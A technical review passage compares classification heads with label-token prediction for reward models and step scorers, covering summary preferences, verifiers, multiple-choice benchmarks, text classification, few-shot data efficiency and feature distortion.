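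Scores of 5 and 3 give a loss of 0.13, and so do scores of 1 and −1, because the loss depends only on the gap between them. The "Yes"/"No" version treats the same two summaries as separate examples, labeling the preferred one "Yes" and the other "No" even if both are good. This version also included a question in its prompt and an additional loss, weighted at 0.01, for predicting the input text. Any of these differences could explain the 1.6-point lead.

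Changing the training data had a larger effect than changing the readout. The same "Yes"/"No" design reached 68.6% on the validation pairs after training on 90,000 comparisons from an older data set, 4.8 points less than after training on 5,000 comparisons from the new one.

In their work on generative verifiers, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to judge whole solutions to reasoning problems. The problems were two word puzzles (joining the last letters of several words, and sorting words alphabetically) and grade-school mathematics from GSM8K. The training data had equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. Their "direct" verifier is given a problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". Its score is the probability of "Yes".

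In best-of-N, the direct verifier performed about as well as the discriminative baseline or slightly better. Both read the logit of a vocabulary token, but the direct verifier uses a meaningful word that follows a question, while the baseline uses a special token that follows no question. The experiment therefore does not test a newly added head.

The two verifiers were also trained differently. The direct verifier learned to write correct solutions as well as judge them, which improved its judgements on all three kinds of problem. The baseline was not trained to write solutions, although Cobbe and colleagues had found that language modelling also helps a verifier with a scalar head. This difference in training could explain all of the direct verifier's slight advantage.

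Tuning is another possible cause. Zhang and colleagues reasonably tuned each design separately, but the baseline's best learning rate was $10^{-7}$, the lowest value they tried, so a lower one might have worked better. The direct verifier generally did best with a rate twenty times higher.

The large improvements in the paper come from a version that writes a critique before answering "Yes" or "No", and averages the score over 32 critiques. The abstract reports an improvement from 37.9% to 53.5% on abstract algebra questions, but 37.9% is the accuracy without any verifier. The baseline verifier reached 50%, so the critiques added 3.5 points. On elementary mathematics they added only 0.5 points, from 90.6% to 91.1%.

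*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on safety classifiers, also reports that next-token prediction performed better than value heads, with a larger difference when classifying inputs than outputs.

### A lead for heads in very small models

In *Punching Above Their Weight*, Sood and Savelka (2026) found the opposite on multiple-choice questions. They trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on five benchmarks. All versions used the same learning rate and number of epochs, and all were trained with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them.

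The two versions take different inputs. Suppose the pens problem offers the answers "A: 15 dollars" and "B: 14 dollars". The head scores the problem paired with "15 dollars", then scores it again paired with "14 dollars". The answer with the higher score is the prediction. In training, a softmax converts these scores into a probability for each answer, and the loss is low if the correct answer has a high probability. The label-token version takes the problem and both answers in a single prompt and learns to reply with the correct letter, "B".

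The table shows the head's gain over the label token in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference with p < 0.05 in McNemar's test, which uses the questions that only one of the two models answered correctly.

| Benchmark | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | +2.45* | +1.48* | +0.34 | +0.11 |
| WinoGrande (filling in a blank) | +3.00* | +0.68 | +0.06 | +0.28 |
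| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | +3.10* | +2.45* | +0.27 | −0.92 |
| SciQ (science questions) | +2.20* | +1.00 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | −0.42 | −0.09 | −1.37 | −1.38 |
| Average | +2.07 | +1.10 | −0.16 | −0.56 |

Sood and Savelka summarise the result as a gain of 2 to 3 points at both of the smaller sizes. That fits four of the five benchmarks at 0.6 billion parameters, but only PIQA at 1.7 billion. In the two larger models, the label token was ahead in five of the ten comparisons, and none of the ten differences was significant. McNemar's test accounts only for chance in which questions a benchmark includes, not for the different results that training the same model again could give.

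The head's advantage may come from how the options are presented. It takes one answer at a time as input, so it doesn't need letters, while the label-token model has to both identify the right answer and match it to its letter. The matching was evidently hard for the smallest model. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-0.6B chose the right letter for 25.6% of the HellaSwag questions, where guessing would give 25%, while the model with 8 billion parameters chose it for 80.1%.

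The summary experiment supports this, because Scheurer and colleagues tried both ways of presenting the options and used label tokens each time. Their GPT-3 model was right 74.2% of the time when it judged one summary at a time, and 71.2% when it read both and answered "A" or "B". This 3-point difference is about as large as the head's lead in the smallest Qwen model, even though the readout stayed the same. The difference is uncertain, since each figure has a standard error of 2 points.

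A fairer test would show the label-token model one answer at a time, followed by a question such as "Is this answer correct?". The score would be its "Yes" logit minus its "No" logit, and the softmax over the candidates would stay the same. The main remaining difference would be the starting weight. Sood and Savelka did not include this version.

The head also used more computation because it runs the backbone once for each option. A question with four options takes four passes over the problem text.

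### Text classification and failed training runs

Sood and Savelka cite an earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2025), which compared a classification head on the last token with a model that writes out the class name. The comparison used a private collection of 2,252 patents with one of five labels each, a public collection of patents that can each have several of 14 labels, and AG News, a set of news articles on four topics.

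The table compares the two methods on the same backbone. Each cell gives the F1 of the head, then the F1 of the written label. This is the ordinary F1, not the one ProcessBench uses. Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained the head with two sizes of LoRA matrix, and the table shows only the better result, a choice that slightly favours the head.

| Backbone | Patents, one label | Patents, several labels | AG News |
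|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.847 / 0.770 | 0.787 / 0.784 | 0.920 / 0.913 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.604 / 0.800 | 0.602 / 0.762 | no head / 0.913 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 / 0.823 | 0.797 / 0.785 | 0.927 / 0.923 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.860 / 0.828 | 0.785 / 0.805 | 0.929 / 0.918 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.826 / 0.853 | 0.772 / 0.819 | 0.921 / 0.928 |

The classification head outperforms the written label in 8 of the 14 pairs, but with Mistral, the largest backbone, the written label does better on all three tasks. Yousefiramandi and Cooney tested significance for only one pair of models on each patent set and found no significant difference (p-values of 0.24 and 0.51). Those tests compared a head on a Llama model with written labels on a Mistral model, so the models differed in both backbone and readout.

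Variation between training runs is a bigger problem. On the patents with several labels, the Llama-3.2-3B head scored 0.785 in one run and 0.858 in another with the same settings. That 7-point gap is larger than most of the differences between the two methods in the table. It could even change which model scores higher, because the Mistral model in the significance test scored about 0.85, which is between the two runs.

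The same Llama head failed to train, ending with an F1 below 0.5, in one of four runs on the first patent set and three of four on the second. All eight runs of the written-label models in the same comparison succeeded. Yousefiramandi and Cooney leave the failed runs out of their averages, so the averages don't reflect how often training fails. They advise others to train each design at least six times.

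Other differences between the models, rather than the readout, may have caused these failures. Only the written-label models had a warm-up period, in which the learning rate rises gradually. They also had four to eight times as many trainable parameters as the heads and used a different version of the optimizer. They trained for 5 epochs, while the heads trained for up to 20, with early stopping and selection of the best checkpoint.

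The written labels had a weakness of their own. With the Mistral model, Yousefiramandi and Cooney tried three formats for the answer:

| Format of the written label | Patents, one label (F1) | Patents, several labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Single letters | 0.753 | 0.262 |
| Full class names | 0.785 | 0.277 |
| A list in JSON, a machine-readable format | 0.850 | 0.838 |

The format alone changes the result by 10 points on the first set and by 58 on the second. The difference on the second set arises mainly because the software has to extract the labels from the model's text and counts any answer it cannot parse as wrong. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the model recognised the right classes.

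The same kind of failure occurred in a small medical study. *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned language models to detect dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture, either by training the model to produce the label "AD" or "Healthy" or by adding a classification head. The medical model MedAlpaca 7B had an F1 of 0.06 for detecting impairment when it produced the label and 0.82 with a head. The test set included 35 impaired people, so a model that found only one of them and raised no false alarms would score 0.06.

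That is the largest advantage for either readout in any of these studies, but it looks like a training failure rather than a typical difference. Two Llama models reached 0.83 with label-token prediction, slightly more than MedAlpaca with its classification head. The test set had only 71 people, so one or two cases could reverse that order.

### Scoring by the likelihood of the text

A language model can also score an answer without a head or a label token, using the probability it assigns to the answer's own words. This probability depends partly on wording, whereas a label token represents a verdict on the text. For example, "The total is 14 dollars" and "That makes 14 dollars in all" are equally correct but can have very different probabilities. Some papers group the two methods together because both use the output layer.

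Sood and Savelka trained one version of each model only to make correct answers more likely. On HellaSwag, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way was right only 66.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% with a classification head and 89.3% with label-token prediction. Its training included no wrong answers, so it had no direct way to learn what makes an answer wrong.

The study also tested models with a readout other than the one they were trained with. The model that scored 90.8% with its classification head fell to 59.2% when the head was removed and the answers were ranked by likelihood. A larger model, with 4 billion parameters, fell from 93.9% with its label token to 68.3% with another readout. These losses are about ten times the study's largest gap between a head and a label token. A scorer therefore has to be tested with the readout and input format it was trained for.

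Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained a linear head and a likelihood-based scorer from each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and loss, and repeated each experiment three times. The likelihood-based scorers were less accurate than the linear heads when the test responses were paraphrases or translations, because they relied more on the particular tokens. They did as well as the heads or better on mathematics and code, which were not the focus of the training data.

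Razin and colleagues extended the analysis to reward models that score a response by the probability of answering "Yes" to a question about it. Their main conclusions about linear heads also held for these models. In this respect, scoring with a "Yes" token is similar to scoring with a linear head, and both differ from using a likelihood score.

### What carries over to scoring steps

The size of the gaps between readouts probably generalizes to step scoring better than their direction does. When training succeeded and the input was similar, changing the readout usually changed accuracy by a few points at most. When Qwen's team kept the backbone and head fixed and changed only the labels, ProcessBench F1 changed by 28 points. Someone building a step scorer can therefore expect to gain more from better labels than from a different readout.

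The advantage of classification heads in small models matters less for most step scorers. Many published scorers have 7 billion parameters or more, and in Sood and Savelka's experiment the advantage had disappeared at 4 billion. A step scorer also doesn't choose from a lettered list of options. Even when a search chooses among several next steps, a PRM normally scores each one separately.

The lead for label tokens may also shrink when a PRM scores all steps in one pass. In the experiments on summaries and whole solutions, the label-token model answered an explicit question placed just before the readout. A one-pass PRM often has only a marker token there, and without the question, the pretrained output layer may help less. Repeating a question after every step is possible, but it makes the input longer.

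Step scoring also removes the difference in losses, because step labels are usually absolute. For example, "12 + 2 = 15" is wrong whatever it is compared with. Both readouts can learn from such labels with the same two-class cross-entropy, so the head does not have to be trained on pairs, as it was in the summary experiment. The software also does not have to parse written answers.

Most of these tests also don't check whether scores work with a fixed cut-off, which step scoring needs. Choosing the better summary, the best solution or the right option requires only a ranking, so adding the same amount to every logit wouldn't change the scorer's choices. But if the scorer has to find the first wrong step by comparing each score with a cut-off, the same shift could make it accept or reject every step. A readout that is 2 points better at ranking could therefore be worse on ProcessBench.

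Finally, none of these experiments trained a model on more than one label per text, so they cannot show whether the two readouts respond differently to noisy step labels or to labels that depend on an earlier error.

Given these failed runs, a comparison on reasoning steps would need to train each readout several times and report any failures alongside the averages. With only one run of each, a gap of 2 or 3 points could come from the random seed.

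The table lists the main comparisons of a head with a label token, and what else changed in each.

| Study | What the model judged | Result | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheurer and colleagues | Which of two summaries people prefer | "Yes"/"No" 73.4%, head 71.8% | Loss, question in the prompt |
| Zhang and colleagues, direct verifier | Whole solutions | "Yes" equal or slightly better | Question in the prompt, extra training on writing solutions; the baseline also reads a vocabulary token |
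| Sood and Savelka | Multiple-choice answers | Head ahead by 2.1 points on average at 0.6 billion parameters, behind by 0.6 at 8 billion | Head reads one option at a time, label model reads all of them |
| Yousefiramandi and Cooney | Topics of patents and news | No significant difference on patents, no consistent winner on news | Number of trained parameters, optimizer, length of training |
| Taherinezhad and colleagues | Signs of dementia in speech | Best label-token F1 0.83; head raised one model from 0.06 to 0.82 | Best results come from different backbones; only 71 test cases |
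| Razin and colleagues | Quality of whole responses | Same main conclusions for both readouts | Question in the prompt for "Yes" |

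## Does predicting a label token need less labelled data?

Predicting label tokens has usually worked better than training a new head on a few dozen labelled examples, but the gap is often small with a few hundred. Most of this evidence comes from text classification in 2021, with models that don't read from left to right. Researchers have also plotted how step scorers improve with more data, but they tested heads and label tokens in separate studies, with different models and tests.

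### The 2021 experiment

Schick and Schütze (2020) claimed that a prompt helps a model learn from few examples, but their method also used unlabelled data and combined several models. In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) set out to measure the effect of the prompt alone.

The study fine-tuned two versions of RoBERTa-large, a bidirectional model with 355 million parameters that was pretrained to fill in masked words. One version had a new classification head. The other put the text into a prompt with a mask token and used the pretrained output layer to predict a label word in its place. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the prompt added "Based on the previous passage" before the question, and the label words were "Yes" and "No". The softmax covered only the label words, so the loss had the same form as the classification head's.

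Le Scao and Rush compared the versions on eight tasks, using from 10 examples to the full dataset. They ran each setting four times, for a total of 1,892 training runs.

Their measure is the number of training examples that the prompt saves. Let $n_H(a)$ and $n_P(a)$ be the numbers of examples that the head and the prompt need to reach accuracy $a$. The advantage is the average difference over the range of accuracies that both reach:

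$$A = \frac{1}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}\int_{a_{\min}}^{a_{\max}}\big(n_H(a)-n_P(a)\big)\,da.$$

Suppose the head needs 500 examples to reach 70% and 1,500 to reach 80%, while the prompt needs 300 and 1,000. The prompt saves 200 examples at 70% and 500 at 80%. If both curves are straight between those points, the average saving from 70% to 80% is 350 examples.

The prompt was worth about 3,500 examples on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. It was worth about 750 on BoolQ and 280 on RTE, a smaller test of the same kind as MNLI. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the head had an advantage worth about 420 examples.

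The comparison slightly favours prompting, because Le Scao and Rush tried several prompts for each task and reported the best. They found that the choice of prompt usually mattered less than the random seed, but picking the best of several noisy results still raises the score a little.

### Random first names as labels

A prompt with label words differs from a head in more than one way, so Le Scao and Rush added a control. They kept the prompt but replaced words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names. The model then has to learn from the training data which name stands for which class. The table splits the prompt's advantage, in training examples, into the part that depends on meaningful words and the part that remains with names:

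| Task | Prompt with meaningful words, compared with head | Meaningful words, compared with names | Prompt with names, compared with head |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3,506 ± 536 | 150 ± 252 | 3,355 ± 612 |
| BoolQ | 752 ± 46 | 299 ± 81 | 453 ± 90 |
| RTE | 282 ± 34 | 404 ± 68 | −122 ± 62 |
| CB | 90 ± 2 | 78 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 |
| WiC | −424 ± 74 | −354 ± 166 | −70 ± 160 |

On MNLI, the meaning of the label words made no clear difference, and the prompt with names still needed about 3,350 fewer examples than the head. On CB, another test of whether a statement follows from a text, with only 250 training examples, the meaning of the label words accounted for 78 of the 90 examples saved. On RTE, the prompt with names did worse than the head, so the prompt's whole advantage depended on meaningful label words.

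Le Scao and Rush suggest that, with enough data, the model learns the new meaning of its labels. Meaningful label words would then help mainly at the start of training, which fits the contrast between CB and MNLI.

### A repeat on other models

Aghajanyan, Okhonko and colleagues (2021), in *HTLM*, repeated the test on three more models: T5-Large, BART-Large and their own HTLM, which they trained on simplified web pages. Each cell gives the full prompt's advantage over a head, then the part that depends on meaningful words:

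| Task | T5-Large | BART-Large | HTLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 5,010 / 300 | 4,020 / 200 | 6,025 / 692 |
| BoolQ | 650 / 350 | 450 / 325 | 855 / 565 |
| RTE | 300 / 608 | 305 / 512 | 840 / 640 |
| CB | 150 / 150 | 125 / 85 | 255 / 255 |
| WiC | −220 / 20 | −110 / −80 | 45 / 80 |

The results mostly follow RoBERTa's. The words contribute little of the advantage on MNLI and most or all of it on CB, and on WiC the head beats the prompt in two of the three models. The paper's tables show that meaningful words account for HTLM's entire advantage on CB, which is 255 examples, although its text attributes that advantage to the wording of the prompt.

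### What a bare marker might lose

Step scorers such as Math-Shepherd predict "+" or "-" at a marker token, without a question or a description of the task. If the saving of 3,355 examples on MNLI came from the prompt's wording, these scorers would lose most of the benefit that Le Scao and Rush measured. The control with names can't show whether it did, because that version, unlike the head, has a task description and also uses the pretrained output layer.

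Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021), in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, tested the wording separately. They trained RoBERTa and a similar model, ALBERT, on 16 examples per class, with another 16 per class for deciding when to stop. One version removed all task wording and kept only the input text, a mask token and meaningful label words. The table shows the average over eight datasets, some scored by accuracy and others by the ordinary F1:

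| Version | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Classification head | 61.3 | 58.1 |
| Label words, no task wording | 69.9 | 70.0 |
| Label words with task wording | 72.1 | 74.2 |

Roughly three-quarters of the gain remains without the prompt's wording. On MNLI, RoBERTa scored 39.4 with a classification head, 61.6 when predicting a label token without the wording, and 66.5 with it, so the wording was probably a small part of the advantage there. On RTE, only the full prompt helped. RoBERTa scored 54.5 with a head, 54.6 without the wording, and 68.8 with it.

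Logan and colleagues also removed both the wording and the meaningful labels, using random tokens as labels. This version still beat the head significantly on three of the eight datasets with RoBERTa and on five with ALBERT. They conclude that part of the benefit comes from predicting a masked word with the pretrained output layer.

A bare marker may therefore lose less than the MNLI result suggests. But part of the remaining benefit may be specific to masked language models. In these experiments, the model predicted the label word at the mask token, as in pretraining, while the head used the hidden state of a separate classification token. In a causal step scorer, both readouts can use the same marker.

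The output layers also differ. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) note in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that a masked model's output layer is usually a small multi-layer network, while a decoder (a model that generates text from left to right) has a single linear map. Predicting a label word in RoBERTa, a masked model, therefore reuses a pretrained layer that a new classification head lacks. A step scorer built on a decoder has no such extra layer to reuse.

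### Tests on left-to-right models

Mosbach and colleagues tested decoders directly, using OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. With 16 examples from RTE, predicting "Yes" or "No" worked better overall than a randomly initialised head. The prompt added little more than a question mark to each example, so this is further evidence that label tokens can help without a task description. However, they compared the two methods only on RTE, and they cite earlier findings that the advantage disappears when there are many examples.

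At 200 examples, the gap was already small in Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Why Lift so Heavy?*. They fine-tuned GPT2-XL and OPT-1.3B on four text-classification tasks, with five random seeds. Each prompt contained one solved example per class. The first two rows of the table have the same input, so only the readout changes:

| Version | GPT2-XL (%) | OPT-1.3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Label words, with solved examples | 77.0 | 73.0 |
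| Head, with solved examples | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Head, without solved examples | 78.5 | 76.3 |

Changing the readout made a difference of about 0.3 points. Removing the solved examples improved the head's results by 1.7 and 3.6 points, so the input mattered more than the readout. Yuan and colleagues did not test label words without the solved examples. They also used 1,000 labelled examples to choose the best version of each model, which a team with only the 200 labels they trained on could not do.

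With much more data, the advantage of predicting a label token is hard to find. Yousefiramandi and Cooney found no consistent winner on AG News, which has 120,000 training examples. In Sood and Savelka's multiple-choice tests, the smallest models did better with classification heads.

### Learning curves for step scorers

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, measured how a label-token scorer improves with more data. The scorer checks reasoning about images and predicts "Yes" or "No" at a marker after each step. The full training set has about 565,000 solutions with 3.17 million step labels from sampled continuations. Li and colleagues trained two backbones on random parts of it and tested them on steps labelled by humans:

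| Share of the solutions | InternVL2.5-8B (F1) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| 5% | 63.3 | 53.5 |
| 10% | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| 25% | 63.4 | 64.4 |
| 50% | 64.0 | 64.5 |
| 100% | 65.1 | 65.6 |

With 5% of the data, InternVL made 86% of its total improvement and Qwen made only 24%. Both use the same readout, labels and marker, so the backbone alone can greatly change how much data a scorer needs. Comparing the learning curve of a head on one backbone with that of label tokens on another would therefore give only weak evidence about which readout needs less data.

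The choice of solutions also matters. Only 7.7% of the solutions contain both good and bad steps. Li and colleagues favoured solutions with this mixture and with good steps that had many successful continuations. With 5% of the data chosen this way, Qwen reached 64.4, 10.9 points more than with a random 5%. The selection uses the labels, so it saves training time but not labelling.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, used classification heads to choose which solutions to label. They put several heads with different random starting weights on one Qwen mathematics backbone. They sent a solution to a language-model judge for labelling only if, at some step up to the first predicted error, the heads' average score was uncertain or the heads disagreed.

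Using half the labels from a pool of 100,000 solutions, this method reached a ProcessBench F1 of 67.3, the same as training on the whole pool. Random selection of the same amount of data scored 3.3 points lower. Using uncertainty alone also worked less well, so the disagreement between heads contributed to the result. Random starting weights are normally a disadvantage of new heads, but they are useful here because they cause the heads to disagree. A single pair of label tokens provides a measure of uncertainty but not of disagreement.

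*R-PRM* (2025) reports how performance changed with the amount of training data for a scorer that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its F1 on ProcessBench rose from 52.6 with 12,800 training samples to 65.2 with 285,000. The written reasoning makes these results unsuitable for comparing label-token prediction with classification heads.

### How much are 3,500 examples worth?

PRM800K has 800,000 step labels, so 3,500 examples would be 0.4% of it. That comparison is rough, because an MNLI example has one label for a whole text, while PRM800K has about eleven labels per solution. Labels within a solution also depend on each other, since every step before the first error counts as acceptable. 3,500 would be 4.7% of PRM800K's 75,000 solutions.

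The value of extra examples depends on how many a team already has. In the InternVL results, increasing the data from 25% to 50%, or by about 141,000 solutions, raised F1 by 0.65 points. At that rate, 3,500 more solutions would add less than 0.02 points. The first 5% of the data, about 28,000 solutions, added 11 points, an average of 1.4 points per 3,500 solutions.

Needing a few hundred or a few thousand fewer examples could therefore matter when only experts can label the steps. ProcessBench, which experts labelled, contains only 3,400 solutions. For a team with 1,000 expert-labelled solutions in a specialised field, an advantage of 750 examples, as on BoolQ, would be substantial. But the team could not rely on it, because the advantage varied widely between tasks and was negative on WiC. Testing both readouts would also require labelled solutions that the team could otherwise use for training.

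## Does predicting a label token make better use of pretrained knowledge?

Predicting a label token makes better use of pretrained knowledge before training starts. A language model can already give useful step scores this way, whereas an untrained classification head gives scores that are random or all the same. The advantage after training is much less certain, because most of the evidence comes from tasks other than step scoring, and a classification head can also be used with good starting weights, a prompt and a language-modelling loss.

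*Constitutional Classifiers* suggests three reasons why next-token prediction beat value heads in safety classification. Next-token prediction is closer to what the model did in pretraining, it adds no new parameters, and its prompt describes the task and the possible classes. The two kinds of classifier differed in all three ways, so the result can't show which difference mattered.

### Scores without any training

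Gadetsky and colleagues tested an untrained readout by giving Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct one reasoning step at a time, with instructions to reply "+" if the step was correct and "-" if it was wrong. They then used the scores of the two tokens to find the most plausible position of the first error. According to the paper, the Qwen team had not trained this model on step labels.

They also trained a PRM with a new two-layer head, starting from the same model. Its training signal came from the same kind of "+" and "-" probabilities, computed over several solutions at once, so it needed no human labels either. The table gives the ProcessBench F1 of both:

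| Part of ProcessBench | Untrained "+" and "-" probabilities | New head trained on such probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 |
| Average | 37.2 | 48.4 |

The untrained readout's average of 37.2 is higher than the averages of Math-Shepherd's scorer, the two RLHFlow scorers and Qwen's head trained on Math-Shepherd data, all of which had hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. The untrained readout had an advantage, because its model is about twice as large and it compares all possible error positions instead of using a cut-off. Its average is also far below the 56.5 of Qwen's head trained on PRM800K. Still, the model could evidently judge many steps before any training on step labels, and the label tokens made that ability usable.

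The right-hand column shows that a scorer can still use this knowledge when a new head replaces the output layer. The model made the judgements through its label tokens, and training transferred them to the head, which ended up 11 points ahead. Joint scoring probably accounts for part of that gain, so the result doesn't show that a head is the better readout.

Gadetsky and colleagues also trained the same design on the human labels in PRM800K. In best-of-8 tests, the two versions were almost equal, at 60.1% without human labels and 60.0% with them. This test is not very sensitive, though, since all the supervised scorers in the comparison were between 60.0% and 60.8%.

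An earlier study used both readouts, but for different questions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked Anthropic's language models to assess themselves in two ways:

- P(True) is the probability that a proposed answer is correct. The prompt contains the question, the answer, and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the score is the probability of the "True" option. This requires no training.
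- P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model would answer a question correctly. It comes from a value head, and the input contains no proposed answer.

For the pens problem, P(True) could assess the answer "15 dollars", while P(IK) would assess only the question.

Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding solved examples improved the calibration more than the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. With the largest model (52 billion parameters), answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than answers in general. Unlike a new head, label-token prediction can therefore benefit from a few labelled examples without any change to the model's weights. Kadavath and colleagues had to fine-tune the model before P(IK), which uses a new head, worked.

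After fine-tuning on trivia questions, P(IK) had a ROC-AUC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.624 on GSM8K. Random guessing would give 0.5. Adding arithmetic, word prediction and Python tasks to the training data raised the GSM8K figure to 0.752. Some of what the head learned from trivia carried over to mathematics, but the head needed more varied training to perform well there.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained the model to give P(IK) in words, by answering "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a percentage. They hoped this version would adapt better to new tasks when the prompt contained examples, but early experiments showed no major gains, so they continued with the head. This is a better comparison of the readouts than P(True) against P(IK), because both versions predict the same quantity. It doesn't support the idea that a verdict in words makes better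 use of pretraining once both readouts have been trained.

### How similar is label prediction to pretraining?

Label prediction has the same form as pretraining, but the text to predict is very different. Lightman and colleagues provide direct evidence of this from step scoring. They trained their scorer to predict label tokens and reported a "large distribution shift" that required low learning rates. They did not train a version with a classification head, which might have needed low learning rates too.

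Part of the shift comes from learning the output format. If the softmax also covers other tokens, training has to move nearly all of the probability to the label tokens, which could produce large early updates whether or not the model can judge the step.

The meaning of the labels also matters. Pretraining data contains many questions answered with "yes" or "no", but few lines of arithmetic followed by a "+" to signal approval. With a rare or newly added token, the model has to learn what each verdict means from the labelled steps, as it would with a classification head. The control experiment with random first names suggests that this hurts performance most when there are few examples.

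The good results of Lightman and colleagues' GPT-4 scorer also can't be credited entirely to ordinary pretraining. Before training the model on step labels, they trained it on extra mathematical text. This included about 500 million tokens of what they call "critiques grading data", which is related to judging and had not been in GPT-4's pretraining data.

Label prediction is most like pretraining when the input asks for a verdict and the label is a natural reply. Zhang and colleagues' direct verifier, which answered a question with "Yes" or "No", generally did best with a higher learning rate than their baseline did. This similarity to pretraining may be the reason, although the two models also had different training tasks.

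### What the prompt contributes

A prompt can help a classification head as well as label-token prediction. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM with a new head, but its input still begins with the instruction to act as a strict judge of mathematical reasoning. So the benefit of a prompt is not in itself a reason to prefer label tokens.

Before training, though, the prompt is useful only with label tokens. The prompt defines "+" and "-", and the pretrained output layer can use those definitions to assign probabilities to the two tokens. A new classification head has random weights, so its scores don't reflect the definitions.

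The prompt can also set the labelling rules. Gadetsky and colleagues told the model to mark every step after the first error as incorrect. Under this rule, a third step "20 − 15 = 5" in the pens solution should get a "-", even though the subtraction is valid. To judge each calculation separately, someone could change one sentence in the prompt. A trained head would need new labels to learn the new rule, and so would a label-token scorer that no longer responds to changes in its prompt after fine-tuning.

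### New parameters and feature distortion

A linear head on a 7-billion-parameter model adds only a few thousand parameters, which the model can learn quickly. The greater risk is to the backbone, because early gradients from a randomly initialized head are arbitrary and can change features that were already useful.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) studies an effect called feature distortion. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data more than those of other inputs. The head adapts to the changed features, so it fits the training data well but can do badly on new kinds of input.

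A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a step has two properties, $x_1$ for correct arithmetic and $x_2$ for consistency with the problem, and the ideal score is $x_1 + x_2$. The backbone computes one feature,

$$h = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2,$$

and pretraining has already produced the ideal values, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The head multiplies this feature by a single number $v$, which should be 1. In all the training steps $x_2$ is 0, so they contain information only about arithmetic.

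If the head trains alone, $v$ rises to 1 and every score is right. If everything trains together from $v = 0$, both $v$ and $b_1$ change until their product is 1. But $b_2$ stays where it was, because nothing in the training data depends on it. With squared error and very small gradient steps, the results are:

| Training method | Final $v$ | Final $b_1$ | Final $b_2$ | Score when only $x_1 = 1$ | Score when only $x_2 = 1$ |
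|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Everything, starting from $v = 0$ | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Everything, starting from $v = 0.9$ | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

All three scorers fit the training data perfectly. They differ only on steps unlike the training steps, where the error is smaller when the head starts close to its ideal value.

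Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks. Their lower bound on the error outside the training data grows with the distance between the starting head and the ideal one. The result covers heads initialized at zero as well as at random, so starting at zero does not prevent distortion.

The best theoretical argument for label tokens is that they make better use of pretrained knowledge. If the difference between the rows for "yes" and "no" already separates good steps from bad ones, the readout starts near its ideal weight and fine-tuning needs to change the backbone less. But an arbitrary label token may start as far from the ideal weight as a random head does, and being part of the original vocabulary gives it no theoretical advantage.

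### Training the head first

The usual remedy is to train the head alone while the backbone stays frozen, and then fine-tune the whole model. Kumar and colleagues tested this on image classification. They trained on one kind of image and tested on similar images and on ten data sets that differed from the training data to varying degrees. For example, one model learned from sketches and then had to recognise photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. The average accuracies were:

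| Training method | Images like the training data (%) | Other images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune everything at once | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Train only the head | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Train the head, then fine-tune everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Fine-tuning everything at once scored 2.2 points higher than training only the head when tested on familiar images, but 6.9 points lower on unfamiliar ones. Training in two stages had the highest average score on both kinds of image. On one data set, it also changed the features only about a seventeenth as much as fine-tuning everything at once.

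Fine-tuning everything at once still did worse than training only the head when training stopped earlier. It reached 61.3%, against 67.1% for head-only training, even when the team used the unfamiliar test images to choose the stopping point and learning rate. Ordinary fine-tuning did beat head-only training on two of the ten data sets, both designed to resemble the training data closely.

For a PRM, the first stage would take little compute. A designer can run the backbone once over the labelled steps, store the hidden states at the markers and fit a head to them. The head then starts the second stage with weights learned from step labels, which might be a better starting point than the rows for "yes" and "no". The designer can do the same for label tokens with little useful meaning by training only their rows first.

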